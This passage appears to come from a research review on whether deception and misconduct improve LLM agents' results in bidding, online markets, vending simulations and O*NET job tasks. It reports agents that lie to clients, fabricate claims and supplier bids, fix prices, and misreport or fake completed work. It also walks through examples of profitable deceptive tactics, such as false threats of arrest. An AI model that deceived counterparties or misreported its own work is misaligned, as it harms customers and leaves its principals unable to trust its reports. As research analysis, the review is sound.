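These results can't show that lying doesn't help, because almost all the agents were already lying. The experiment has no honest group, so it only compares agents that lied often with agents that lied slightly more often. Ying and colleagues also gave both bidders the same permission. In their longer contests, where the agents could question each other over several turns, exactly one bidder won each time, so giving both permission could not raise the average win rate, however much lying helped. When Kimi bid against Qwen, Kimi won 80 per cent of contests without permission and 66 per cent with it, while Qwen's win rate rose from 20 to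 34 per cent. Ying and colleagues take Kimi's decline as evidence that controlled deception beats indiscriminate lying, but Qwen won more often with the same permission.

One bidder won more often when it could learn by studying the transcript after a contest, working out why it had won or lost, and rewriting its own instructions. The six models' win rates rose from 0–12 per cent to 24–56 per cent with permission to deceive, and from 2–10 per cent to 20–48 per cent without it. The share of turns containing a falsehood also rose for every model. With permission, Qwen's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent and its share of deceptive turns from 70 to 82 per cent, although its average number of false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82.

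These gains might have come from deception or from practice. An agent that reads the client's comments can learn to lie more convincingly, but it can also learn to address each requirement or state its price more clearly. Only one bidder rewrote its instructions, so it also competed against a rival that had not practised.

Ying and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they steered what agents learned, telling some to win by being the best option and not to lie, and encouraging others to deceive. This part of the study used three models and ten scenarios. Gemini won every contest after learning under the honesty instruction, and Kimi won 90 per cent after learning to deceive. The instructions made a larger difference when agents applied what they had learned in one scenario to nine new ones. Qwen won all nine when steered towards deception and 67 per cent when steered towards honesty.

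The agents steered towards honesty still deceived in about 40 per cent of turns, so the 33-point difference does not measure how much performance agents lose by being honest. In the original scenarios, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session after honesty guidance, compared with about 3.7 for agents that had learned without any steering. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition it counts falsehoods. Because they compared agents that lied under different instructions, an honest bidder might have done better or worse than either.

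Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with the methods. An agent that sends one proposal has one turn per session, so the share of sessions containing a falsehood should equal the share of turns containing one. For GPT-5 without permission, however, 94 per cent of sessions but only 64 per cent of turns contain a falsehood. In the same contests, the two bidders' win rates add up to far less than 100 per cent, although the client is instructed to name a winner.

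The two papers' results are compatible, though they appear to conflict. El and Zou trained one competitor and left its opponent unchanged. Ying and colleagues gave both competitors permission to lie, so neither gained an advantage. When they let one bidder learn, their design was much like El and Zou's, and success and misconduct both rose, as they had in El and Zou's experiment. Neither paper includes an honest agent with the same practice, so neither shows how much of the improvement an honest agent could have achieved.

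### False claims and reputation in an online market

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that lying wins sales. They showed simulated shoppers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features, and asked them to choose the best value for money. If the invented features made no difference, shoppers would choose the dishonest listing about half the time. Shoppers running on Gemma-3-27B chose it 80 per cent of the time when it had one invented feature and 90–99 per cent of the time when it had several. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it at least 95 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B almost always chose it.

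Because the product was the same in both listings, the added features must have caused the difference. But the shoppers had little opportunity to be suspicious, since they saw no reviews or ratings, had never bought from either seller, and were instructed to judge by the listed attributes and the price. Human shoppers might discount an implausibly long list of features. The test also stops at purchase, so it measures the gain from a lie but not any later harm.

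Yang and colleagues added those consequences in a simulated market where 30 merchants, each running on a language model, revised their listings over several rounds. The simulator recorded which claims were true, but the platform hosting the market had access only to complaints, including some from satisfied customers who complained by mistake. When complaints were high, the platform lowered the merchant's star rating, which reduced the number of buyers the merchant reached.

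A simple penalty proportional to complaints hurts honest merchants too, since they also receive mistaken complaints. A strong version of it cost them 9 per cent of their sales. Yang and colleagues therefore had the platform forgive complaints up to a threshold. Above the threshold, the loss of reputation is

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − threshold)

where c sets the overall severity, r is the merchant's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is about 3.6. A merchant with a perfect reputation therefore loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess of complaints as one with none. The reason is an assumption that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so that each lie by a trusted seller produces fewer complaints. With this rule, honest merchants kept all their sales, while merchants that fabricated claims lost reputation and then customers.

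The penalty reduced the gain from lying, but it's less clear that it removed the gain. Yang and colleagues measured a fabricating merchant's sales as a share of its own full volume, which doesn't show whether it sold less over the whole period than an honest merchant would have. They also worked out what a perfectly calculating liar could do. Let x be the share of its added claims that are false, g the chance that a misled customer complains, and e the chance that a satisfied one complains by mistake. If the merchant reaches all its potential buyers, its complaint rate is

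gx + e(1 − x)

If the platform forgives complaints up to (1 + m)e, the merchant can avoid any penalty as long as

x ≤ me / (g − e)

If e is 5 per cent and m is 50 per cent, the threshold is 7.5 per cent, about the level in the simulation. If 55 per cent of misled customers complain, a liar can safely invent 5 per cent of its added claims. If 10 per cent complain, it can invent half of them, and if 7.5 per cent complain, it can invent them all. This kind of reputation system therefore leaves some gain from lying, and the gain grows quickly as misled customers complain less often.

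Real language models were much worse at this than the ideal liar. Yang and colleagues explained the threshold to agents and told them to stay just below it, but the agents invented 47–77 per cent of their added claims and their reputations collapsed.

The penalty alone hardly changed how much the ordinary merchants fabricated. They cut back only when the software followed a fall in their rating with a note that their last change to the listing was hurting them and that they should reverse it. When this was repeated in later rounds, the fabricated share fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A general note about organisation and wording, sent at the same times, had no effect.

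Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because merchants that suffered no penalty never received the note and kept lying. That may be partly right, but the note also told the merchant what to do, so some of the change could be obedience. Either way, the merchants had kept lying even as it cost them sales, much as the agents that Taraz and colleagues studied kept deceiving their coworkers for almost no gain.

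Instructions to be honest didn't work well either. Under competitive pressure, merchants told to be honest still fabricated 63–80 per cent of their added claims, and five other wordings left the problem largely in place. If a researcher compares an agent permitted to lie with one told not to, both may therefore lie, as they did in Ying and colleagues' comparison, and the researcher is then likely to underestimate any advantage that lying brings. To avoid this, the researcher would have to check what each agent wrote and block false statements before the counterpart saw them.

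### A simulated year of running vending machines

Vending machine experiments have agents run a whole business instead of making a single sale. In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench Arena, several agents, usually four, each run a vending business at the same location for a year. They each start with $500 and pay a daily fee of $2. They buy stock from suppliers, set prices, and can exchange emails, goods and money with their rivals. Each agent's score is its profit, and the instructions neither encourage nor forbid misconduct.

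Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied these agents with Harper Jung of Harvard and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the agents withheld refunds from customers and colluded on prices. Soltes said the misconduct was "deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability". This describes the agents' motive, but an agent trying to maximize profit can still lose money. Withholding a refund saves cash immediately, but finding out whether it raises profit over the year would require running the same business again with an agent that pays refunds. According to another team that used the same data, the working paper, *Robber Bots*, draws qualitative examples from the simulation and does not measure how common the misconduct is.

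Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails between agents in 20 simulated years, covering 13 models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify each email and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They classed 12.6 per cent as misaligned, meaning the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. In one email, an agent using the name Charlie Downs proposed that rival operators all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

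About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails were false factual claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. For example, agents made 137 false claims about payments, although a banking tool would have shown them the truth and they had often consulted it within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues searched summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate misconduct and found it in 33 of the 218 misaligned emails for which they had summaries. Most of these 33 emails involved collusion, and none was a false factual claim. The summaries leave out some of the models' reasoning, so 33 is a minimum. The result is hard to reconcile with Soltes's confident view unless the two teams mostly examined different conduct, which seems likely because Soltes emphasised refunds and price-fixing.

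Li and colleagues did not test whether misaligned emails raised profit. Models that earned more when running a business alone were neither more nor less likely to send such emails (a rank correlation of −0.07 across 12 models). The same models averaged $3,076 in profit when working alone and $1,447 when competing with rivals, but sharing customers could explain the drop without any misconduct.

Li and colleagues also found that the odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same counterpart. The association persisted when they compared each agent with its own usual behaviour. If it is causal, an agent that deceives a regular trading partner can expect more deception in return, a disadvantage that would not show up in a single sale or bid.

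In a July 2026 vending test, Claude Opus 5 set a record average final balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An invented rival offer might well persuade a real supplier to lower its price, but Opus 5 may also have been better at choosing stock and setting prices. Nobody appears to have compared it with a version that negotiated honestly, so it is unclear whether the fabricated bids raised its profit.

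Accounts also differ on which run produced the record balance. TechRepublic describes agents competing with each other, while TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says each agent worked alone. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished second in the competitive version, with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400. If TechFeed is right, the record isn't evidence of whether Opus 5 gained an advantage over rivals by misbehaving.

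### Task features that predict a gain

None of these researchers varied task features one at a time, so a list of features that let misconduct raise performance has to rest partly on economic theory. The experiments give stronger evidence for some features than for others.

The evidence that deception can raise performance is strongest for tasks with a counterpart who can be persuaded. The padded listings succeeded because a shopper had to choose between listings, and the bidders' lies could work only because there was a client to believe them. Bookkeeping for an owner who checks every line offers no similar opportunity for deception. Some counterparts are also easier to mislead than others, as shown by the gap between Gemma and the other shoppers when a listing had only one invented feature.

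Buyers' inability to verify quality also matters, although the experiments assumed this more than they tested it. Neither the client in the bidding contests nor the shoppers in the online market could check any claim before choosing. They would probably have rejected many of the false claims if they had had a simple way to check, such as a certificate from an independent laboratory. The client hiring a web developer would have discovered a missed deadline, but the contest ended before the work began. Discovering poor quality on delivery protects a buyer only if the buyer can then refuse to pay, complain or go elsewhere.

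That makes deception more favourable in one-off dealings than in repeated ones. An agent selling a house may never deal with the buyer again, while one supplying fish to a restaurant every week will lose future orders if the fish is not fresh. Results from the simulated market support this, since fabrication went unpenalised on the first sale but reduced later sales through the merchant's rating. Ratings can make even a single purchase resemble a repeated dealing, because they let later customers learn from the buyer's experience, but only if the buyer realised that something was wrong.

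A performance measure that leaves out complaints can make deception look more profitable than it is. El and Zou counted audience choices, and Ying and colleagues counted contracts won. The vending agents' score covers a single year, so losing a customer after that doesn't lower it. Firms create the same problem when they judge a sales agent by contracts signed this month and count later cancellations against another department.

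The argument that weak detection favors deception rests mainly on a calculation of how much a liar can safely invent when few misled customers complain. Detection is likely to be weak when the victim never learns the truth, when the harm comes years later, or when small losses are spread across many people. An agent therefore risks less by overstating the health benefits of a vitamin pill, a credence good, than by overstating the size of a sofa.

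Close competition may belong on the list too. Yang and colleagues found that merchants rarely fabricated when their product differed from everyone else's, but did so much more often when many merchants sold nearly the same thing. This finding is about how often merchants lie, but the gain from lying probably follows the same pattern, because an invented feature can decide the choice between two otherwise identical products and matters less when one clearly suits the buyer better.

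These features describe deception better than other kinds of harm. Price-fixing needs a few sellers who can reach an understanding and keep to it, and an authority that doesn't notice. It doesn't need a persuadable customer or any doubt about quality, since shoppers can see the higher price and pay it because no rival charges less.

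## Writing a coding scheme and applying it to job tasks

The experiments suggest what to look for in a task, such as a buyer who can't check a seller's claim, but O*NET's task statements seldom include such details. The statements describe the work as a conscientious employer would want it done. For instance, insurance sales agents monitor claims to "ensure they are settled equitably for both the client and the insurer". No task statement includes settling claims for as little as claimants will accept, although some insurers may well reward that.

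To judge whether dishonesty would improve performance on a task, a coder needs to know how the principal measures performance, who else the work affects, and how likely someone is to discover the dishonesty. Most task statements omit most of this information. College Board's *Claims Adjusters and Examiners*, a careers page that reproduces O*NET wording, contains an exception. Adjusters settle claims partly "to contribute to a reduced loss ratio". The loss ratio is the share of premium income that an insurer pays out in claims, so the coder knows that the insurer gains when claimants receive less. But the same sentence calls for "fair and prompt disposal of cases", and it does not show whether a claimant could recognise an unfair offer.

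These missing details also affect how agents behave. *CheatBench* (2026) tests whether agents violate expectations of honest work in ten categories of task. The amount of cheating it measures depends on how the task is framed, which tools the agent may use and how the grader behaves. These results are evidence about agents' propensity to cheat, but the same details probably also change how much cheating would improve their performance.

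### Statements, activities and scenarios

The simplest approach is to code each task statement as written, which keeps the codes easy to combine with other O*NET data. But each coder has to imagine the facts a statement leaves out, and two careful coders may imagine different workplaces.

Coding O*NET's broader work activities takes less reading than coding tasks, but the broader wording omits the purpose of debt collection, as it did for insurance sales. One task listed for O*NET's *Bill and Account Collectors* is "Persuade customers to pay amounts due on credit accounts, damage claims, or nonpayable checks". The detailed activities for the same occupation include "Collect deposits, payments or fees" and "Negotiate financial arrangements", neither of which mentions persuasion. "Selling or Influencing Others" isn't among the 15 general activities on the page, so a researcher using that heading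 to find persuasive work would miss debt collectors.

Broad task descriptions can also obscure opportunities for deception in claims adjusting. O*NET's *How do they match* lists the task "Report overpayments, underpayments, and other irregularities". An agent could save its insurer money by reporting only the overpayments. A coder who saw only the broader line on the same page, "Report information to managers or other personnel", would have no indication of this.

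A researcher can instead attach a written scenario to each task, specifying who employs the agent, how they judge it and who checks the work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) provides a precedent, with work scenarios that include performance targets. In one, an agent has to flag legal risks in data-processing contracts, but a checking program rejects any report containing words such as "penalties" or "high risk". The model GLM-5.1 reported the risks accurately when it had an explicit mandate to meet the target. When it had only a vaguer incentive, it rationalised a way around the problem without mentioning that the checking program conflicted with its job. The contracts and the job were the same in both versions, so a researcher could not have predicted the difference from a one-sentence description of contract review.

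Scenarios give coders the same facts to judge, and researchers can later run agents on them to see whether the coders were right. But a coder's answer depends on the scenario chosen, since for almost any task one can invent a workplace where cheating helps or one where it never does. Scenarios also add work, since three for every task statement in the current O*NET release would make 56,514 items.

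A reasonable compromise is to keep counting task statements but write a short default scenario for each one before coding starts. Researchers can draw some of the content from O*NET's data on working conditions. For example, 34 per cent of insurance sales agents called their work highly competitive, and 40 per cent of debt collectors said they faced conflict every day. These figures describe whole occupations, though, so researchers still have to decide whether they fit each task.

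### Choosing tasks that an agent could do

Much of the O*NET list is physical work that a software agent cannot do. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced a filter to remove this work, and other researchers have since reused it. Shao and colleagues began with 18,796 task statements from 923 occupations. They asked the language model GPT-4o "Does this job mainly involve using computers?" about each occupation, and whether each task could be finished on a computer. They also dropped statements without a core or supplemental label and tasks that people do monthly or less often. That left 2,131 tasks, or 11 per cent of the original list, in 287 occupations.

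The filter suited its original purpose of asking workers what they wanted AI agents to do, but it is less suitable for finding tasks where dishonesty could improve an agent's performance. Car mechanics don't mainly use computers, so the occupation question would probably exclude them, although an agent could easily write a garage's repair estimates and recommend work that the car doesn't need. The frequency rule excludes rare tasks with high stakes, such as renegotiating a supply contract once a year.

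Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar filter in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* and found that GPT-4o had wrongly excluded occupations, such as nursing, that researchers widely regard as exposed to AI. They exempted 427 occupations from the filter and ended up with 10,131 tasks, nearly five times as many as Shao and colleagues. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the skills people write for AI agents, excluded only tasks without a valid importance rating and kept 17,951 of 18,797.

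The choice of filter can change the result even if the coding of each task stays the same. Suppose, using invented rates, that dishonesty would improve performance on 20 per cent of the 2,131 tasks in the narrow list and on 5 per cent of all other tasks. If each wider list includes all the tasks in the narrow one, the share of tasks in each list where dishonesty would help is as follows.

| List | Tasks | Tasks where dishonesty pays | Share |
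|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 2,131 | 426 | 20.0% |
| Ranjit and colleagues | 10,131 | 826 | 8.2% |
| *Who Delegates to AI?* | 17,951 | 1,217 | 6.8% |
| No filter | 18,796 | 1,259 | 6.7% |

The same judgements could produce a headline of "one task in five" or "one task in fifteen", depending on which tasks the filter keeps. If researchers publish the filter and a code for every task, others can recalculate the share for a different list. This will matter more as agents improve, because a filter from 2025 may exclude work that later agents can do.

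### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an untested illustration with invented thresholds. The coder assumes by default that an ordinary employer judges the agent by the measures it normally uses for people doing that task, and counts any losses over one year. The coder then answers five questions.

1. Whom does the task affect besides the principal?
2. What could an agent do to mislead or harm those people?
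3. Would the principal's measure of performance reward the best such tactic more than the best permitted one?
4. How likely is somebody to discover the tactic, and what would the principal then lose?
5. Does the tactic break the law, a professional code, or only a strict rule against creating false beliefs?

A debt collector's task of persuading customers to pay, for example, affects the debtor and anyone who depends on her income. An AI agent doing this task could falsely threaten her with arrest or tell her that no repayment plan is available when one is.

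An employer probably judges collection agents by how much money they recover. If an honest offer of a repayment plan brings in $400 on average and a threat of arrest brings in $500, the threat earns the employer an extra $100. If discovery would cost the employer $1,000 in damages and legal fees, the threat pays only when the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. Many debtors don't know their rights, which lowers that chance, but recordings of the agent's calls could raise it.

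The threat is illegal in the United States, so it breaks every standard. Lying about the repayment plan breaks the strict honesty rule and may also break the law. The coder therefore has to answer the questions about reward and discovery separately for each standard.

A task statement covers many workplaces, and a deceptive or harmful tactic that works in one may fail in another. The final code therefore records how common it is across workplaces for avoiding such tactics to reduce performance by at least 5 per cent.

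| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No forbidden tactic would help the principal |
| 1 | A forbidden tactic could help, but it usually fails or gains less than 5 per cent |
| 2 | A forbidden tactic gains at least 5 per cent in some ordinary workplaces, but not in most |
| 3 | A forbidden tactic gains at least 5 per cent in most ordinary workplaces |

The coder also flags a task D if the best forbidden tactic deceives a counterpart, and H if the tactic endangers a counterpart's health, safety or liberty, or leaves them more than $500 worse off. A task can have either flag without the other.

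P means that the agent could deceive its own principal by faking the work. It is recorded separately and doesn't affect the code from 0 to 3. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with human workers on 16 tasks and found that the agents often fabricated data to produce plausible results. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, includes a cybersecurity case in which an agent couldn't reach the resource it was supposed to check. The agent recognised the failure but reported a conclusion that conflicted with it. Incentives increased deception in all three kinds of task in the benchmark. The risk of such deception is greatest when the recipient sees only the final report.

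A task gets the P flag only if its results wouldn't reveal the deception within a month. Without this limit, P would apply to nearly every task. For example, a collection agent that only pretends to make calls will soon bring in less money, so its task doesn't get the flag.

### Eight statements coded

The table applies the scheme to eight O*NET statements, some of them shortened. "Law" shows the code when the constrained agent only has to obey the law, and "Strict" shows the code when it must also never create a false belief. The codes are judgements, and no experiment has measured the payoffs.

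| Work | Task statement | Best forbidden tactic | Law | Strict | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (insurance sales agents) | "Explain features, advantages, and disadvantages of various policies" | Hide or deny an exclusion | 1 | 3 | D, H |
| Debt collection (bill and account collectors) | "Persuade customers to pay amounts due" | Threaten arrest | 2 | 2 | D, H |
| Claims adjusting (claims adjusters) | "Investigate, evaluate, and settle claims" | Say that a low offer is the most the policy allows | 2 | 3 | D, H, P |
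| Purchasing (logistics analysts) | "Contact potential vendors to determine material availability" | Exaggerate the planned order | 0 | 1 | D, P |
| Nursing (acute care nurses) | "Diagnose acute conditions that could result in rapid physiological deterioration" | Exaggerate a condition to sell more treatment | 1 | 1 | D, H |
| Software (web developers) | "Back up files from Web sites to local directories" | None | 0 | 0 | P |
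| Accounting (accountants and auditors) | "Prepare, examine, or analyze accounting records" | Hide losses from a lender | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | D, H, P |
| Law (compliance officers) | "inform concerned parties of licensing decisions or appeals processes" | Obscure the right to appeal | 0 or 1 | 0 or 2 | D, H |

The insurance statement shows how much the standard can matter. The coding assumes that an agency can legally disclose exclusions only in the written policy, so an agent that only has to obey the law doesn't have to mention that floods are excluded. An unscrupulous agent could claim that the policy covers floods, but the written policy would prove the lie, so the extra gain is probably small. The strict rule also forbids staying silent about the exclusion, so an agent that follows it loses the sales that silence would bring.

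If the claims adjusting task didn't mention the loss ratio, a coder might take the word "fair" literally and give the task a 0. Claimants seldom know exactly what their policy allows, so a false statement about the limit could often succeed. Regulators and courts can punish such a statement, so the legal code is only 2. The strict rule also forbids lawful bluffs, such as calling an offer final when it isn't.

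The code for the nursing task depends on considering only the task as stated. Billing is a separate task, even though a hospital might earn more by exaggerating on its invoices how ill its patients are. A false diagnosis of an acute condition would lead to tests and urgent treatment, and other staff would soon see that something was wrong. Similarly, the logistics analyst's task is to find out whether a supplier has the material, and asking honestly is usually enough. Exaggerating the size of the order might persuade the supplier to reserve scarce stock, but a supplier that deals with the buyer regularly will learn to ignore the exaggeration.

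The task of backing up a website gets a 0 because dishonesty can't make the backup more useful to the site's owner. It also gets a P flag because an agent that reports a backup it never made might not be caught until the site fails.

Reasonable coders would disagree about the accounting statement. One might imagine a firm that wants accurate accounts for its own decisions, as the shop owner did, and choose 0. Another might imagine a firm about to show its accounts to a bank, where hiding a loss could get it a cheaper loan, and choose 2. The words "Prepare, examine, or analyze" fit either reading. The statement is even harder to code if the accountant is an outside auditor, because the company pays for the audit but investors rely on it.

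Coders disagree about the licensing letter because they have different principals in mind. Suppose an agent writes to people whose licence applications a public authority has rejected. A letter that obscures the right to appeal would reduce the number of appeals. A coder who thinks of the principal as a public body that wants correct decisions will choose 0, since discouraging valid appeals defeats its purpose, while one who thinks of a manager with a backlog and a limited budget will see a clear gain. The law may require the letter to mention appeals but is less likely to require a clear explanation, so the strict code is higher than the legal one.

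It would be better to write a scenario for each workplace and keep both codes than to average the two coders' answers. A code of 1 means that a dishonest tactic could help but usually fails, so averaging a 0 and a 2 would misdescribe both the firm that wants accurate books and the one that wants a loan. Agreement statistics can show how often coders disagree, but not which workplace is more common.

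If tasks coded 2 or 3 count as affected, the strict rule gives a total of three out of eight when both disputed tasks get their lower code. The total rises to five when both get their higher code. Under the law alone, it is two or three. The eight tasks are a deliberate mix of occupations, so these proportions can't be used to estimate the share of affected tasks in the economy, but they show how much a few ambiguous statements can change a total.

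### A study that asked a model for risks

Nobody appears to have published a coding of the whole O*NET list by whether deception or harm would improve an agent's performance. The closest work in method may be *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios from 2,078 O*NET tasks. It classed only eight of the scenarios, or 0.1 per cent, as manipulative behaviour by the agent. The study did not set out to measure how often deception improves an agent's performance, so the low figure does not show that deception is almost irrelevant to paid work.

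The tasks come from 209 occupations in 20 industries. La Malfa and colleagues credit the selection to Shao and colleagues, but the numbers of tasks and occupations match a list that Ranjit and colleagues made while building their survey sample. Ranjit and colleagues took at most ten tasks per occupation and favoured those that people do often and that AI is likely to affect. If La Malfa and colleagues used that list, their tasks aren't representative of all work, or even of all computer work.

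For each task, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for up to five risk scenarios. Their prompt described three layers of risk: the agent with its goals and surroundings, its dealings with people, and its wider effects on organisations and society. The model labelled each scenario by severity and by whether the agent replaced or assisted a worker. The framework did allow for agents that exploit a badly chosen target, such as a quality-control agent that halts production by calling every item defective to maximise its detection score. But that agent harms its own principal, whereas the flood omission makes money for the agency.

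To check the scenarios, La Malfa and colleagues recruited 45 workers from ten occupations. They drew ten scenarios at random for each occupation, and each worker rated the ten for their own occupation. The 450 ratings therefore cover only about 100 different scenarios. The workers' ratings averaged 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for connection to the task. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated all 8,356 scenarios, and its ratings averaged higher, at 4.81 and 4.60.

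These ratings suggest that most of the scenarios make sense, but not that the list is complete, because the workers judged only what the model had produced and nobody asked them what it had missed. If the 100 scenarios were typical of the whole set, there was only about a 9 per cent chance that they included any of the eight manipulative ones.

La Malfa and colleagues then sorted the scenarios into 15 categories, extending an existing list of AI risks with the help of 233 real incidents and agent failures. The largest categories are erroneous actions by agents, with 2,558 scenarios (30.6 per cent), and the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, with 1,782 (21.3 per cent). In a separate test, 26 workers found the new list slightly easier to use than an earlier one, rating it 5.75 out of 7 against 5.46. The model rated the severity of the eight manipulative scenarios as critical for three,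 high for one and limited for four.

Some deception may be counted under other categories, because each scenario went into only one category. La Malfa and colleagues counted 57 cases of fabrication under defective outputs. A scenario in which an agent misleads customers and damages the firm's reputation could have gone under reputational risks, which has 518 scenarios. Adding the fabrication cases to the manipulative ones would raise the total to 65, still less than 1 per cent, and many fabrications wouldn't count as raising performance because they would hurt the principal.

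The more important problem is that the model was asked to look for risks, and such a request tends to produce failures. Someone who asks what could go wrong when an agent explains insurance policies will hear that it may quote the wrong premium, confuse the customer or leave human staff out of practice. But if the agent omits the flood exclusion and the customer buys, the agency sees a successful sale. Estimating how much performance an agent loses by avoiding such tactics requires finding the cases where dishonesty succeeds.

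La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading their frequencies as estimates of how often these risks occur in real workplaces, and say that the choice of tasks, prompt and model may have shaped the results. The frequencies also count scenarios rather than tasks, so even a perfect count would not give the share of tasks affected. Each task produced about four scenarios on average, so a task with one profitable deception could also add three ordinary mistakes to the total.

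A researcher could test how much the question affects the count by giving the same model the same 2,078 tasks and asking what an agent that cared only about its principal's profit would do that an honest one would refuse to do, and whether that would still be profitable after complaints and penalties. If the model described profitable deception on hundreds of tasks, the original count of eight would reflect the question more than the tasks. The new count could easily be too high, though, because a language model asked for a profitable lie will probably supply one, even for backing up a website. The prompt would need to let the model answer that no such tactic is profitable, and the researcher would need to include some tasks for which experiments have already measured the payoffs, to see how often the model invents a gain.

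## Coding records of actual AI use

A record of AI use contains what a particular person asked for, whereas someone coding a job description has to imagine the workplace. Few organisations can build an AI usage index from usage records, because only AI providers see directly what people do with their tools. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) made this point when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic last updated the index on June 26, 2026.

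### How Anthropic builds its index

For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from February 5 to 12 on the Claude.ai website and the company's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Because a single week can be unusual, Anthropic (2026) instead sampled some conversations every day for its June report. In the daily samples, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

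Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* to measure how complex a task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal. Claude also matches each conversation to an O*NET task, which Anthropic links to the occupation that typically performs it. The June report added a label for the main output, such as an email or a spreadsheet. If a shop owner asked for a stern letter to a customer who hadn't paid, Claude might label the conversation as work, match it to a debt collector's task and record the output as a letter.

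Anthropic publishes totals rather than transcripts. According to the documentation for *aieconindex*, a software package for loading the data, the index uses a privacy system called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. In one comparison in the June report, Anthropic also merged occupations that had few records. These precautions protect users, but they could hide a dishonest tactic that appears in only a few dozen conversations about one kind of work.

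Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user is learning something, developing work with Claude or asking for feedback on their own work. In November 2025, Appel and colleagues classed 52 per cent of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. In API traffic, automation was more common than augmentation.

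These categories don't show whether an agent dealt with a counterpart. A user who asks for a sales email and sends it unchanged has automated the writing, but could have removed any false claim first. In an automated customer service system, Claude's reply may go straight to the customer.

### Which work appears in the records

Software work dominates the index, and the kinds of work in which deception seems most likely to improve an agent's performance are harder to find. The table gives shares from several of Anthropic's reports, and some of these figures are out of date.

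| Work | Share of use | Period and source of records |
|---|---|---|
| Software (computer and mathematical tasks) | Roughly 30% | June 2026 report |
| Software, API only | 46% | November 2025 |
| Management | 4% | June 2026 report |
| Business and finance | 5.9% | Claude.ai, report of February 2025 |
| Sales | No share in the June report's main text | |
| Legal | No share in the June report's main text | |

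According to Anthropic's March report, the software share of API traffic had grown further by February 2026. The finance figure, from Anthropic's first report, is too old to treat as current. Anthropic's *Economic Research* describes traditional business tasks as a declining share of use during 2025. Anthropic releases usage tables with its reports, so a researcher could probably calculate the missing shares. In the March report, Anthropic also found that two categories had each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months: automated sales and outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and automated trading and market monitoring.

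Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. Appel and colleagues found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025, about a sixth of the O*NET list, but one task, correcting errors in software, made up 6 per cent of conversations. A random sample of records would therefore contain a lot of debugging and perhaps no debt collection.

A conversation matched to an O*NET task may not be paid work. Anthropic's June report found that personal use makes up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends, across chat and Cowork, a version of Claude that can carry out longer tasks. Someone who asks Claude to explain a flood exclusion in her home insurance could be matched to the insurance agent's task of explaining policies, although she is the customer and has no reason to deceive herself. The occupation in the index may also differ from the user's. Managers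 made up 23 per cent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things.

Even the unit of counting can change the shares. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small API calls, and the index labels each one as a separate task. If a sales system worked the same way, one call might look up a customer's worries and another draft an email exploiting them. A coder who saw the calls separately might find nothing wrong with either.

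### Agent configurations and Copilot conversations

*Who Delegates to AI?*, the study of skill files mentioned earlier, examines how people set up agents rather than what they say to them. A skill file contains a short description of a job and reusable instructions for an agent to do it. The study began with about 3.8 million files from 282,200 public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. About half could not be retrieved. The study kept 887,568 after removing files that were too short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicates.

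A language model converted each file's description and each O*NET task statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The study then calculated each task's similarity to every file, averaged those scores, and combined the averages for each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks. Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

The averaging makes the index a poor guide to rare or specialised work. Suppose a debt collection task has a similarity of 0.1 to every file. If 1,000 of those files were replaced by ones that match the task perfectly, with a similarity of 1, its average would rise only to about 0.101. The index also doesn't measure how often people use an agent, since a published file may never run and the study counts duplicate descriptions once. That may partly explain why the index's ranking of occupations correlates only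 weakly (0.26) with a ranking based on Claude use.

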